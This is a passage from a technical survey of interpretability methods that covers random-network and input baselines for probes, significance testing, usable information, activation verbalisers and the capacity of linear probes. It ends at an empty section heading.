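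Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data memorises combinations of neighbouring words along with their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify the word a fixed number of positions away, from a set of about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The untrained LSTMs beat every trained one. Training made neighbouring words harder to recover and grammar easier to recover, so the trained networks' tagging scores probably don't come from memorised neighbours. This agrees with Hewitt and Liang's finding that word identities were harder to read from ELMo's trained second layer than from an untrained ELMo.

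Part-of-speech probes were more accurate on the untrained LSTM's first layer (93.7%) than on its second (90.5%). So if a property is easier to decode from an early layer of a trained network, the architecture alone may be the reason.

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) probed vectors that represent whole sentences. The untrained networks had random weights but received word embeddings from fastText, a separately trained model. Probes of one untrained LSTM did nearly as well as probes of the same architecture trained to translate English into French. They scored 89.2% against the trained network's 89.5% on the tense of the main verb, and 73.3% against 73.2% on spotting sentences in which a random noun or verb had been replaced.

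These two results probably have different causes. A plain average of the fastText embeddings scored 89.1% on tense, so the random LSTM only needed to preserve that information. On replaced words, the average scored 54.2%, barely above chance, so the random LSTM made the answer easier to decode. Random recurrent weights do preserve some word order, which averaging discards, but Conneau and colleagues doubt that this is enough to explain the result, because the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence. They offered no other explanation. In a preliminary check, the probe on the random LSTM classified 83% of sentences as altered, when only about half were.

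### A significance test against random networks

A comparison with one random network does not show how much random networks vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of spots tested.

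To run the test, a researcher makes *B* randomised copies of the network and trains the same probe on each. She then counts how many of these null scores are at least as high as the observed score, the one from the trained network:

*p* = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (*B* + 1)

If the trained network were another random draw, all *B* + 1 scores would be interchangeable, and the trained network would have the highest score with probability 1/(*B* + 1). The formula adds 1 to the numerator and denominator because the trained network is one of the *B* + 1 networks being compared. This keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold for any *B*.

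With *B* = 20 null scores, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048. If even one null score equals or exceeds the observed score, *p* rises to at least 2/21, or 0.095, so the trained network's score must exceed all twenty to meet the usual threshold of 0.05. With *B* = 100, the smallest possible *p* is 1/101, or 0.0099, and *p* stays below 0.05 if up to four null scores equal or exceed the observed score (5/101 = 0.0495), but not if five do (6/101 = 0.059). The extra draws allow smaller steps between *p*-values and give the test a better chance of detecting a real difference.

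Testing more layers requires more random networks. BERT-base, a language model from 2018, has twelve layers, and the simplest correction for twelve tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. A p-value that small is impossible with *B* = 100 random networks and requires at least 239.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and the location of cities

*Dead Salmons* applies the test to three probing tasks, each with *B* = 100. In the first, linear probes used BERT's activations, averaged over the words of the text, to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but their results did not differ significantly from those for the random reinitialisations at any layer. A random network can do well because reviews contain words like "awful" and "superb", and the averaged activations still roughly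 reflect which words occurred.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment that the experiment was too small to detect. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. Each linear probe was trained on only 900 sentences with 768 activations per sentence, so it could fit almost any labelling of them, and the scores were probably noisy.

In the second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech for the words in 500 sentences. Only probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks, and the margin was much smaller than their margin over always guessing the most common tag.

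The third experiment repeats part of a well-known study of whether language models represent geography. Linear probes predicted a place's latitude and longitude from the activations its name produced in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the blocks after them were random. R-squared was about 0.45 at the embeddings and fell to about 0.38 after the last random block. Probes did slightly better on the trained blocks than on the random ones, and the difference was significant by the last layers.

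That difference was slight, but it was also about 25 times the standard deviation of the null scores. When random networks all get nearly the same score, even a small improvement equals many standard deviations. Reporting the gain in R-squared or accuracy as well is therefore more informative.

### What to randomise

The geography experiment used a different null from the other two, and the choice determines what a significant result means.

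| Comparison network | What a higher score for the trained network shows |
|---|---|
| All weights random, including embeddings | Training helped somewhere, perhaps only by giving similar words similar embeddings |
| Trained embeddings, all later weights random | The trained blocks preserve or add something that random blocks do not |
| One random block, the rest trained | The score depends on what that block learned |
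| A partly trained checkpoint | Later training made the property easier to decode |

When only one block is random, the later blocks receive input unlike any they saw in training, because they were trained on the original block's output. A low probe score at the last layer could come from that disruption. Probing directly after the random block avoids this problem.

A partly trained checkpoint is usually a stricter baseline than random weights. A maze agent saved before it could reliably reach the coin may already have filters that respond to walls and yellow patches. If the distance to the coin is much easier to decode from the finished agent than from this checkpoint, basic vision alone does not explain the difference.

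*Dead Salmons* also lists random rotations of the activations. These are not useful for testing an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can undo the rotation by rotating its weights, but they can test a claim that individual neurons stand for particular concepts.

### When the baseline misleads

An untrained network can be too weak a baseline, because its random layers can lose information from the input. In Conneau and colleagues' experiments, an untrained convolutional network scored 78.2% on tense, and the same architecture trained on English–French translation scored 87.9%. But a plain average of the input word embeddings scored 89.1%, so training at most taught the network to lose less of the tense information they contained.

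The drop in scores was much larger on the task of identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contains. The average of the embeddings scored 91.6%, while the untrained convolutional network scored 17.1% and one of the untrained LSTMs 43.8%. The other untrained LSTM, which differs only in how it combines its activations into one vector, scored 88.8%, so a small architectural choice can move the baseline by 45 points.

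The same problem affects the geography result. *Dead Salmons* concludes that Pythia-160m learns to encode space beyond the geometry of its embeddings. That conclusion requires the last layers to score higher than the embeddings, which score 0.45, but the test compares them with the 0.38 that remains after random blocks. A trained network would also pass if its blocks only lost less spatial information than random blocks do. The researcher should therefore also probe the input or the embeddings, and compare the trained network with whichever baseline scores higher.

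A non-significant result does not show that the information is absent. BERT's early and late layers did not beat the random networks on parts of speech, but much of that information is available from the words themselves and survives random layers. The test can detect only an increase over that amount. The two probes can also reach equal scores in different ways, as Hewitt and Liang's selectivity scores for ELMo suggested. Reducing the probes' training data, as Zhang and Bowman did, can also reveal whether one relies more on memorisation.

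### Methods that do not train a probe on labels

The baseline is just as useful for other ways of reading activations. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) look for concepts in language models without training anything. They feed in one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and record only whether each activation is positive or negative. For a concept such as animals or emotions, they take 50 example tokens and look for activations whose sign distinguishes the examples from other tokens. If an activation is positive for a share *p* of the examples and *q* of the rest of the vocabulary, its score is (1 + |*p* − *q*|)/2. A concept counts as detectable if its best activation scores at least 0.75.

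Nearly all of the 175 concepts were detectable in the trained models. With random weights, none were detectable in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 were in Mistral 7B. This is reassuring, though it rests on a single random draw of weights for each model. It is also consistent with the high baselines for probes. If every word has its own random embedding, a fixed rule can find nothing in common between "dog" and "horse", but a probe with enough labels can memorise each word.

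The average scores in the random models were still 0.60 to 0.68. Nalagatla and colleagues attribute this to similarities between the input embeddings that pass through the random layers. Chance could explain most of it, because each score is the highest among several thousand activations. By their figures, meaningless groups of 50 tokens can reach about 0.63 to 0.65 in the trained models when the highest score is selected like this.

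Sparse autoencoders did much worse on this check. A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to reconstruct a network's activations from a large set of units called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one concept. Because there are often tens of thousands of latents, a language model writes an explanation of each one. A latent's interpretability score measures how well the language model can then use the explanation to recognise the words on which the latent is active.

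*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to ones trained on randomised versions of those models. The interpretability scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. The scores differed more for the smallest models.

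Another control replaced each word's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that the same word had a different vector every time. The interpretability scores then fell to near chance. This suggests that the random networks scored well because they pass on word identity, which the noise destroys. The latents support this, since in random networks a latent was typically active on one word or a handful of words at every depth. In trained networks, the latents became less tied to particular words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. The interpretability score doesn't capture this difference because "active on the word *Tuesday*" counts as a good explanation.

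Word identity may not account for everything that can be decoded from an untrained network. Heap and colleagues passed various data, including Gaussian noise, through a small random network and found that sparse autoencoders could reconstruct its outputs with fewer active units than they needed for its inputs. Random layers may therefore create some of the sparse structure that the autoencoders find.

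Heap and colleagues also found that the size of the random weights matters. Weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than Pythia's actual starting weights did. They suggest that weight size affects how activations grow from layer to layer. A researcher who uses only the starting weights as a baseline could mistake an effect of weight size for something the model learned.

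The finding may not extend to games. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which sparse autoencoders recovered considerably more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because many of its concepts correspond to rare words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder and left the language model as it was. This is more like a control task, since it tests how much the autoencoder's own training contributes to the score. In one version they fixed the latents' directions at random values, and in another they fixed the patterns that activate the latents. In a third they let the directions move, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. These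 baselines nearly matched fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for probes that read a few latents.

The third version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point. This leaves considerable room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues also have evidence from artificial data with 3,200 known features. On the more realistic version of that data, four kinds of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%.

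## Can activations tell us more about an objective than the input does?

An input baseline is the same probe trained on the input instead of the activations. It can be hard to beat, as averaged word embeddings were in Conneau and colleagues' experiments. Information theory suggests that this is unsurprising, because a network computes its activations from its input, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the input does. Whether that makes probing pointless depends on how we define information.

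### The input holds at least as much information

The entropy of a label *Y* measures how uncertain it is before anyone looks at the data. In bits, it is

H(*Y*) = −Σ p(*y*) log₂ p(*y*)

If a coin is equally likely to be in any of a maze's four corners, its position *Y* has an entropy H(*Y*) of 2 bits. The conditional entropy H(*Y* | *R*) is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains for someone who knows *R*. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty, I(*Y*; *R*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *R*). If an activation *R* shows only whether the coin is on the left or the right, two corners remain possible, so H(*Y* | *R*) is 1 bit and the activation holds 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information about the corner.

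Now let *X* be the input and *R* = *f*(*X*) the activations. The lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) give a short proof that the activations cannot hold more information about the label than the input does:

I(*Y*; *X*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*, *f*(*X*)) ≥ H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *f*(*X*)) = I(*Y*; *R*)

The second equality holds because anyone who has *X* can compute *f*(*X*), so also being told *f*(*X*) doesn't change the uncertainty. The inequality holds because forgetting *X* can't reduce the uncertainty. This result is called the data processing inequality.

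The proof assumes nothing about the network's architecture or training, but *X* must include everything that varies and affects the activations. For an agent with memory, *X* is the whole history of its observations, and for a language model that reasons in writing, *X* includes the reasoning so far. The proof also covers labels that are facts about the network, such as the value its critic assigns to a position, because the critic computes that value from the input too.

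The proof assumes a single fixed network. If the label identifies which of several agents produced the activations, a picture of a maze contains no information about the label, but the activations may, because they also depend on the agent's weights.

For one fixed network, the activations and the input often carry the same amount of information about the objective. They do if no two inputs produce the same activations, because the activations then determine the input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability 1, different prompts produce different activations in standard GPT-style language models, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. The squared distance between two prompts' activations is an analytic function of the weights, which is a strong kind of smoothness.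 Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have probability 0 of landing in. It is not zero everywhere, because it is easy to construct weights that give the two prompts different activations.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. They recovered 100 prompts exactly from GPT-2's activations, one token at a time, by trying candidate tokens until one reproduced the activations. The proof assumes smooth non-linear functions, so it does not cover networks that replace negative numbers with zero. The activations of such a network may hold less information than the input.

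### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues followed this reasoning to its conclusion in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They define probing as estimating I(*Y*; *R*). A probe *q* assigns a probability to each label, and its average loss H_q(*Y* | *R*) is always at least as large as the true conditional entropy:

H_q(*Y* | *R*) = H(*Y* | *R*) + (average divergence of the probe's probabilities from the true ones)

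The divergence is never negative, so H(*Y*) − H_q(*Y* | *R*) is a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. One should therefore use the best probe available, however complex. Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the activations encode a property or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a false choice, because a probe can learn the task from the activations only if they contain the information it needs.

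The argument implies that if BERT's activations determine the sentence, a perfect probe on them would measure the information in the sentence, so we would learn about English and nothing about BERT. Its proponents accept this awkward consequence. Likewise, a perfect probe on the maze agent could recover the walls from the activations, run a shortest-path search, and output the walking distance to the coin. It could do the same with an untrained agent whose activations preserved the picture of the maze.

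They still wanted a baseline, so they replaced control tasks with control functions. A control function *c* takes the activations and discards part of what they contain. Theirs identifies the word and then substitutes a vector that is the same wherever the word occurs. The information this removes is called the gain:

G = I(*Y*; *R*) − I(*Y*; *c*(*R*)) = H(*Y* | *c*(*R*)) − H(*Y* | *R*)

For part-of-speech tagging, the gain measures how much the rest of the sentence reduces uncertainty about a word's tag once the word is known. Pimentel and colleagues estimated it for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, training 50 MLPs for each estimate and keeping the best. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits with no input, 0.39 bits given the word's fastText embedding, and 0.23 bits given BERT's activations. The gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty.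 It was positive in only five of the eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, the gain was positive in all eleven, but never much above 12%.

The true gain cannot be negative, because *c*(*R*) is a function of *R*. The estimate for Turkish tags was −0.13 bits, so the probe on BERT's activations must have missed some of the information in them.

The same problem appears with a second control function, which represents each word by an arbitrary vector that the probe adjusts during training. An arbitrary vector identifies a word as well as a fastText vector does, so both have the same mutual information with the tag. Yet the remaining uncertainty in Turkish was 0.23 bits with fastText and 0.88 bits with the arbitrary vectors. This is probably because fastText builds its vectors partly from sequences of letters, so a word missing from the probe's training data can have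 a vector similar to that of a word in the data. This difference matters to any real probe, but mutual information does not measure it. Pimentel and colleagues do not define how easily a probe can extract information, and they concede that future work should.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had already proposed a measure of this kind in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They give the example of coded messages intercepted from an enemy. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the code. Everyone else can use the information only after the messages are decrypted.

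Their definition starts from a predictive family *V*, the set of predictors available to the reader, such as all linear probes. Each predictor *f* turns an input *x*, or no input (∅), into probabilities for the labels. The family must let the reader ignore the input, which ensures that having more input never hurts. Predictive V-entropy is the lowest average loss that the family can reach, with or without the input:

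H_V(*Y* | *X*) = inf_{*f* ∈ *V*} E[−log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*)]

H_V(*Y*) = inf_{*f* ∈ *V*} E[−log₂ *f*[∅](*y*)]

Usable information, or V-information, is the difference between them:

I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

If *V* contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If *V* contains linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, it is proportional to R-squared times the variance of the label. A linear probe's R-squared is therefore a measure of usable information.

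Computation can create usable information. Suppose we have ten random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and *Y* is their parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd. The ten bits determine *Y*, so they hold 1 bit of Shannon information about it.

Now suppose that the reader can only use logistic regression, which predicts P(*Y* = 1) = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Any nine of the bits leave the parity completely open, so no single bit is correlated with it. With all weights at zero, the reader always answers 50% and has a loss of 1 bit. At that point the slope of the loss with respect to the weight *wᵢ* is proportional to

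E[(½ − *Y*) *xᵢ*] = ¼ − ¼ = 0

The slope with respect to *b* is also zero. Because the loss is convex, a point where all the slopes are zero is a minimum. The lowest possible loss is therefore 1 bit, the same as without any input, so the usable information is 0.

If a network computes the parity and stores it in one activation, the same reader can put a large weight on that activation and bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The usable information is then 1 bit, equal to the Shannon information, which was already 1 bit before the network computed the parity.

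The zero depends on how one scores the probe. The rule "odd if at least five bits are 1" is also linear, and it is right for 638 of the 1,024 possible inputs, or 62%. A linear probe scored by accuracy might therefore seem to find some information about parity in the raw bits.

Walking distance in a maze is plausibly similar to parity. The picture determines the distance, but a weighted sum of pixels is a poor way to compute it.

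### Conditional probing

If the input and the activations contain different parts of the answer, subtracting the input's usable information from that of the activations understates what the activations add. Suppose the label is the corner in which the coin lies, and the input baseline gives only left or right while the activations give only top or bottom. Each provides 1 bit, so the difference is 0, even though the activations provide the bit that the baseline lacks.

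Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline *B* followed by zeros, and the other receives *B* followed by the activations *R*. The difference between their losses estimates the conditional usable information:

I_V(*R* → *Y* | *B*) = H_V(*Y* | *B*) − H_V(*Y* | *B*, *R*)

For the coin, one bit of uncertainty remains given *B* and none remains given both *B* and *R*, so the conditional measure is 1 bit. This measure is never lower than the result of subtraction, because a probe that receives both *B* and *R* can make no use of *B*. Pimentel and colleagues' gain is also a conditional quantity when the reader is unlimited, but they estimate it by subtraction, with one probe on *R* and another on *c*(*R*).

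The main experiment tests Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that ELMo's first context layer beats its second on part-of-speech tags only because it makes words easier to identify. Hewitt and colleagues used the embeddings below both layers, which do not depend on context, as the baseline. They trained linear probes for five properties, with these results in bits:

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
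|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, finer tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, the first layer's lead shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 or 0.01, so much of it did come from information already in the embeddings, as Hewitt and Liang suspected. The remaining lead may be estimation error. For sentiment in the first layer, the conditional figure is lower than the subtracted one, which is impossible for the true quantities, so some estimates must be off by about 0.01 bits.

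The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, a language model with twelve layers after its embeddings. Subtracting the baseline made part-of-speech information seem to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information already available from the embeddings faded, while the information from context lasted much deeper into the network. Conditioning did not change the results for named entities or sentiment.

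### The answer depends on the reader and the encoding

A more powerful probe gains less from the activations. A large enough MLP can compute parity from the raw bits, so the stored parity adds nothing. If the baseline is the whole input and the probe is unlimited, the conditional information is always zero, by the data processing inequality. Any claim that activations contain something "beyond the input" is therefore relative to a family of probes. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, and deliberately do not recommend a particular family.

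An input baseline does not replace an untrained network either. If the ten bits pass through one very wide random layer that replaces negative numbers with zero, a weighted sum of the layer's outputs can reproduce any labelling of the 1,024 inputs, including parity. A linear reader then has the full bit of usable information about parity, even though the layer is untrained.

A probe needs only a few examples to find the parity in a network that stores it as one activation, but it probably needs examples of most of the possible inputs to find it in this random layer. Usable information doesn't reflect this difference, because it is defined by the best predictor in the family, however many examples it takes to find. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, propose a measure that depends on the number of labelled examples the reader has seen.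 It can be negative when there are few examples, and it approaches usable information as the number grows. With very little data, their probes overfit BERT's many activations and did worse than a prediction that ignored the activations.

The baseline also depends on how the input is encoded. For an image, a researcher might use raw pixels or a list of the squares with walls. For text, many studies use a classifier on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give less weight to words found in many texts. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses four baselines for a probe of authorship: character sequences; words and word pairs; 14 surface statistics, such as sentence length; and the average of the model's own input embeddings. The last is useful because it contains what the model has learned about single words, but none of what its layers compute from them.

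*Structured but Silent* (2026) includes a tougher baseline, a separate neural network called E5 that turns whole sentences into vectors. The task is to predict which capabilities a question demands, using 220 questions with deliberately misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time on the property that the wording disguised. Baselines using word counts, word sequences and E5 all scored about 62%, so the choice of text encoding made little difference here.

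A probe's advantage over a text classifier can also depend on the test set. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains probes to separate unsafe prompts from harmless ones that sound unsafe. On XSTest, which supplied the training data, probes on four models had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text classifier. On prompts that other people had written using a different method, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64, so the weakest probe had almost no advantage.

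Another mistake is to give the baseline only part of the input. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes for a model's decision whether to intervene beat a TF-IDF classifier modestly before the model reasons and substantially afterwards. It concludes that reasoning adds decision information to the activations. But the classifier seems to have used only the prompt, while the later activations also depend on the reasoning the model had written. If that text reveals the decision, a classifier that also uses it might match the probes.

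### A floor from word statistics

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how an input baseline can change the interpretation of a result. The study probes OLMo-2 1B, a language model with published training checkpoints, on telling apart paired sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". For each set of pairs, a TF-IDF classifier on single words provides a baseline, which the study calls a lexical floor.

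| Difference between the sentences | Lexical floor | Training step at which probes reach 70% | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| One positive or negative adjective | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammatical or not | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The probes reach 70% on morality before grammar, but they reach it in exactly the order of the floors. The timing may therefore only reflect how well single words predict the answer, not what the model learns first. Reblitz-Richardson accepts this and does not rely on the timing.

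The third set is meant to require context. In one of its pairs, someone lies to her parents either to "protect" or to "humiliate" her younger brother. The pairs follow four patterns, and the main test uses three for training and the fourth for testing. The fourth pattern shares with the others almost none of the words that distinguish the two versions in a pair. At the end of OLMo's training, the probe scored 84.8% on the unseen pattern, and a word-count classifier scored 59.8%.

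Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral meaning from context. The word-count baseline is too weak to support this conclusion, because it treats "humiliate" and "guilty" as unrelated. The model's embeddings probably place such words near each other, since both are negative, so a probe could transfer from one to the other without using context. Averaged input embeddings, as in *Represented but misread*, would be a fairer baseline. The result does show that the probe relies on more than a memorised list of words.

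### Do descriptions of activations say more than the text?

Some recent methods replace the probe with a language model, called a verbaliser, that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them in words. A researcher could ask it directly what the other model's goal is. But a verbaliser is powerful and has extensive knowledge of its own, so it might recover the input text from the activations and infer the goal from that text.

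Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods. Patchscopes inserts the activations of one token into the verbaliser, with no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning, or LIT, inserts the activations of all tokens into a verbaliser trained to answer questions about them. An existing benchmark gives the target model a text about, say, the United States and asks the verbaliser for the currency. As an input baseline, they gave the text itself to an ordinary copy of the same model. These are the average accuracies over six categories of question:

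| Model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Access to the activations gave no overall advantage. To test whether a verbaliser could succeed by recovering the text, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from Llama's activations at layer 15. They then gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama, which again averaged 0.64. The benchmark therefore cannot rule out that LIT works by reconstructing the text, though this result does not prove that it does.

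A better test needs facts that only the target model has been trained on. Researchers invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target model on their biographies, which the verbaliser was never given. In the first version, the attributes fit stereotypes about the names, and LIT got the country right 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only baseline. In the second version, the attributes were shuffled among the people, and LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. In the third, both names and attributes were made up, and all methods scored zero on all six attributes. The 72% therefore probably came from the verbaliser's own associations with the names rather than from knowledge in the activations. LIT also had an unfair advantage over the baseline because it was trained to answer briefly and an answer had to appear within 20 tokens.

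After the shuffle, Patchscopes still scored 24% on favourite sports and 27% on board games. But it produces an answer for every layer of the verbaliser and is counted as correct if any of them is right. Because there are few common sports and board games, it can succeed by luck.

They also reversed the experiment, training the verbaliser but not the target on the invented facts. A faithful description of the target's activations should then contain none of these facts. LIT scored 12 to 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24 to 50%. Guessing explains some of this, as each attribute had at most ten possible values. But when both models had been trained on the facts, the scores were about the same, at 20 to 33% for LIT on most attributes and 18 to 47% for Patchscopes. The verbaliser apparently identified the names from the activations and answered using the facts from its own training.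 A verbaliser asked about a model's goal could likewise identify the situation from the activations and output the goal that most models would have in it.

Verbalisers can do better than this. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a verbaliser on about a million examples of several kinds. They tested it on 20 models that another team had trained, each to give hints about a different secret word without saying it. The verbaliser named the secret word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that did not contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The data processing inequality allows this because the secret word varies between models.

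This makes secret words a closer parallel to training objectives than facts about the input are, but it does not show that finding them requires looking inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues also compared the oracle with methods that use only the model's outputs. The best of these methods had the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat the output-only methods on two of the three kinds of secret and did worse on the third.

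Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles are hard to evaluate because they can recover the input text from activations. The team designed new training questions to discourage this. A language model splits a piece of written reasoning in two and asks something about the second part that is hard to answer from the words of the first but might be answerable from its activations. The team also tested how well an existing oracle could explain why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning, using Qwen3-8B with the full text as a text-only baseline. With the activations of the last 50 tokens, the oracle averaged 2.10 points out of 5, which was higher than the baseline. With only the final token's activations, it scored 1.26.

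## How powerful should a probe be?

A probe that is too weak misses signals that the network holds, and one that is too strong can compute the answer itself. Suppose a network computes the parity of ten random bits and stores it as whether two activations have the same sign. A linear probe may find nothing, because neither activation alone is correlated with the parity. A large MLP finds the parity easily, but with enough examples it would also find the parity in a network that only copied the ten bits.

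The choice of probe can decide the result. Arghal and colleagues decoded the contents of grid squares from GPT-OSS-20B with 39.1% accuracy using a linear probe and 75.7% using an MLP. Hewitt and Liang proposed shrinking or regularising the probe until it was selective, but researchers still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for selectivity.

Methods that intervene on the network have the same problem. To show that a network implements a certain algorithm, researchers look for a map between its activations and the algorithm's variables. They use the map to change a variable, then check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an arbitrarily complex map can match any network to any algorithm. They also found maps that worked 100% of the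 time for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With more training, however, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. This suggests measuring how complex a map must be to produce a result, rather than fixing a limit in advance.

### Linear probes can fit random labels

A linear probe is weak only if it has many examples compared with the number of activations it reads. Suppose it reads *d* activations and has *n* examples with yes-or-no labels. There are 2ⁿ ways to label the examples. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) gives the number of these labelings, C(*n*, *d*), that a weighted sum can separate without error. The count assumes that the examples are in general position, meaning any *d* or fewer of them are linearly independent.

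Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Start with *n* examples and add one more. Every separable labelling of the first *n* can be extended by giving the new example the label that a separating boundary assigns to it. If some separating boundary passes exactly through the new example, tilting it slightly puts the example on either side, so both labels work. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(*n*, *d* − 1) labellings. Therefore

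C(*n* + 1, *d*) = C(*n*, *d*) + C(*n*, *d* − 1)

A single example can have either label, so C(1, *d*) = 2. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

C(*n*, *d*) = 2 Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} (*n* − 1 choose *i*)

With four examples and two activations, this is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8, or half of the 16 possible labellings.

Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the fraction of labellings that are separable, which is also the probability of getting at most *d* − 1 heads in *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If *n* is no larger than *d*, there are too few tosses to get more than *d* − 1 heads. The fraction is then 1, and a linear probe can fit any labels whatsoever. If *n* = 2*d*, there are 2*d* − 1 tosses, and at most *d* − 1 heads means fewer heads than tails, which has a probability of exactly one half. Cover therefore calls 2*d* the natural capacity of a linear classifier, or two examples per weight. (A probe that also learns a constant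 has one more weight.)

When *d* is large, the share of labellings that a linear probe can fit drops abruptly around 2*d* examples. With 4,096 activations, a linear probe can fit about 98% of the labellings of 8,000 examples but only about 1% of the labellings of 8,400. The maze network of Mini and colleagues has 32,768 activations at the layer they studied. If those activations were in general position, a linear probe that read all of them could fit any labelling of 10,000 mazes.

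Cover's count assumes that the activations are in general position, and they may well not be. Activations often lie close to a space with far fewer dimensions. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the count to such data. It divides the data into pieces and finds that the capacity is twice the number of dimensions spanned by the piece that spans the fewest. If all the maze activations lay in one 100-dimensional subspace, the capacity would be 200 mazes instead of 65,536. A researcher who doesn't know the dimension of her data can shuffle the labels and see how well the probe fits the shuffled labels in training.

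A probe can fit its training labels without being able to predict new ones. Cover calls a new example ambiguous if two boundaries that fit the training data classify it differently. For random labels and large *d*, nearly every new example is ambiguous until *n* passes 2*d*. Beyond that, the probability of ambiguity is about 1/(*n*/*d* − 1), which is still one half at *n* = 3*d*. Cover did not account for examples of the same class clustering together. Real activations often cluster this way, which is why a probe trained on few examples can still predict well, and why its held-out accuracy is informative when its training accuracy is not.

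### Null probes on unrelated topics

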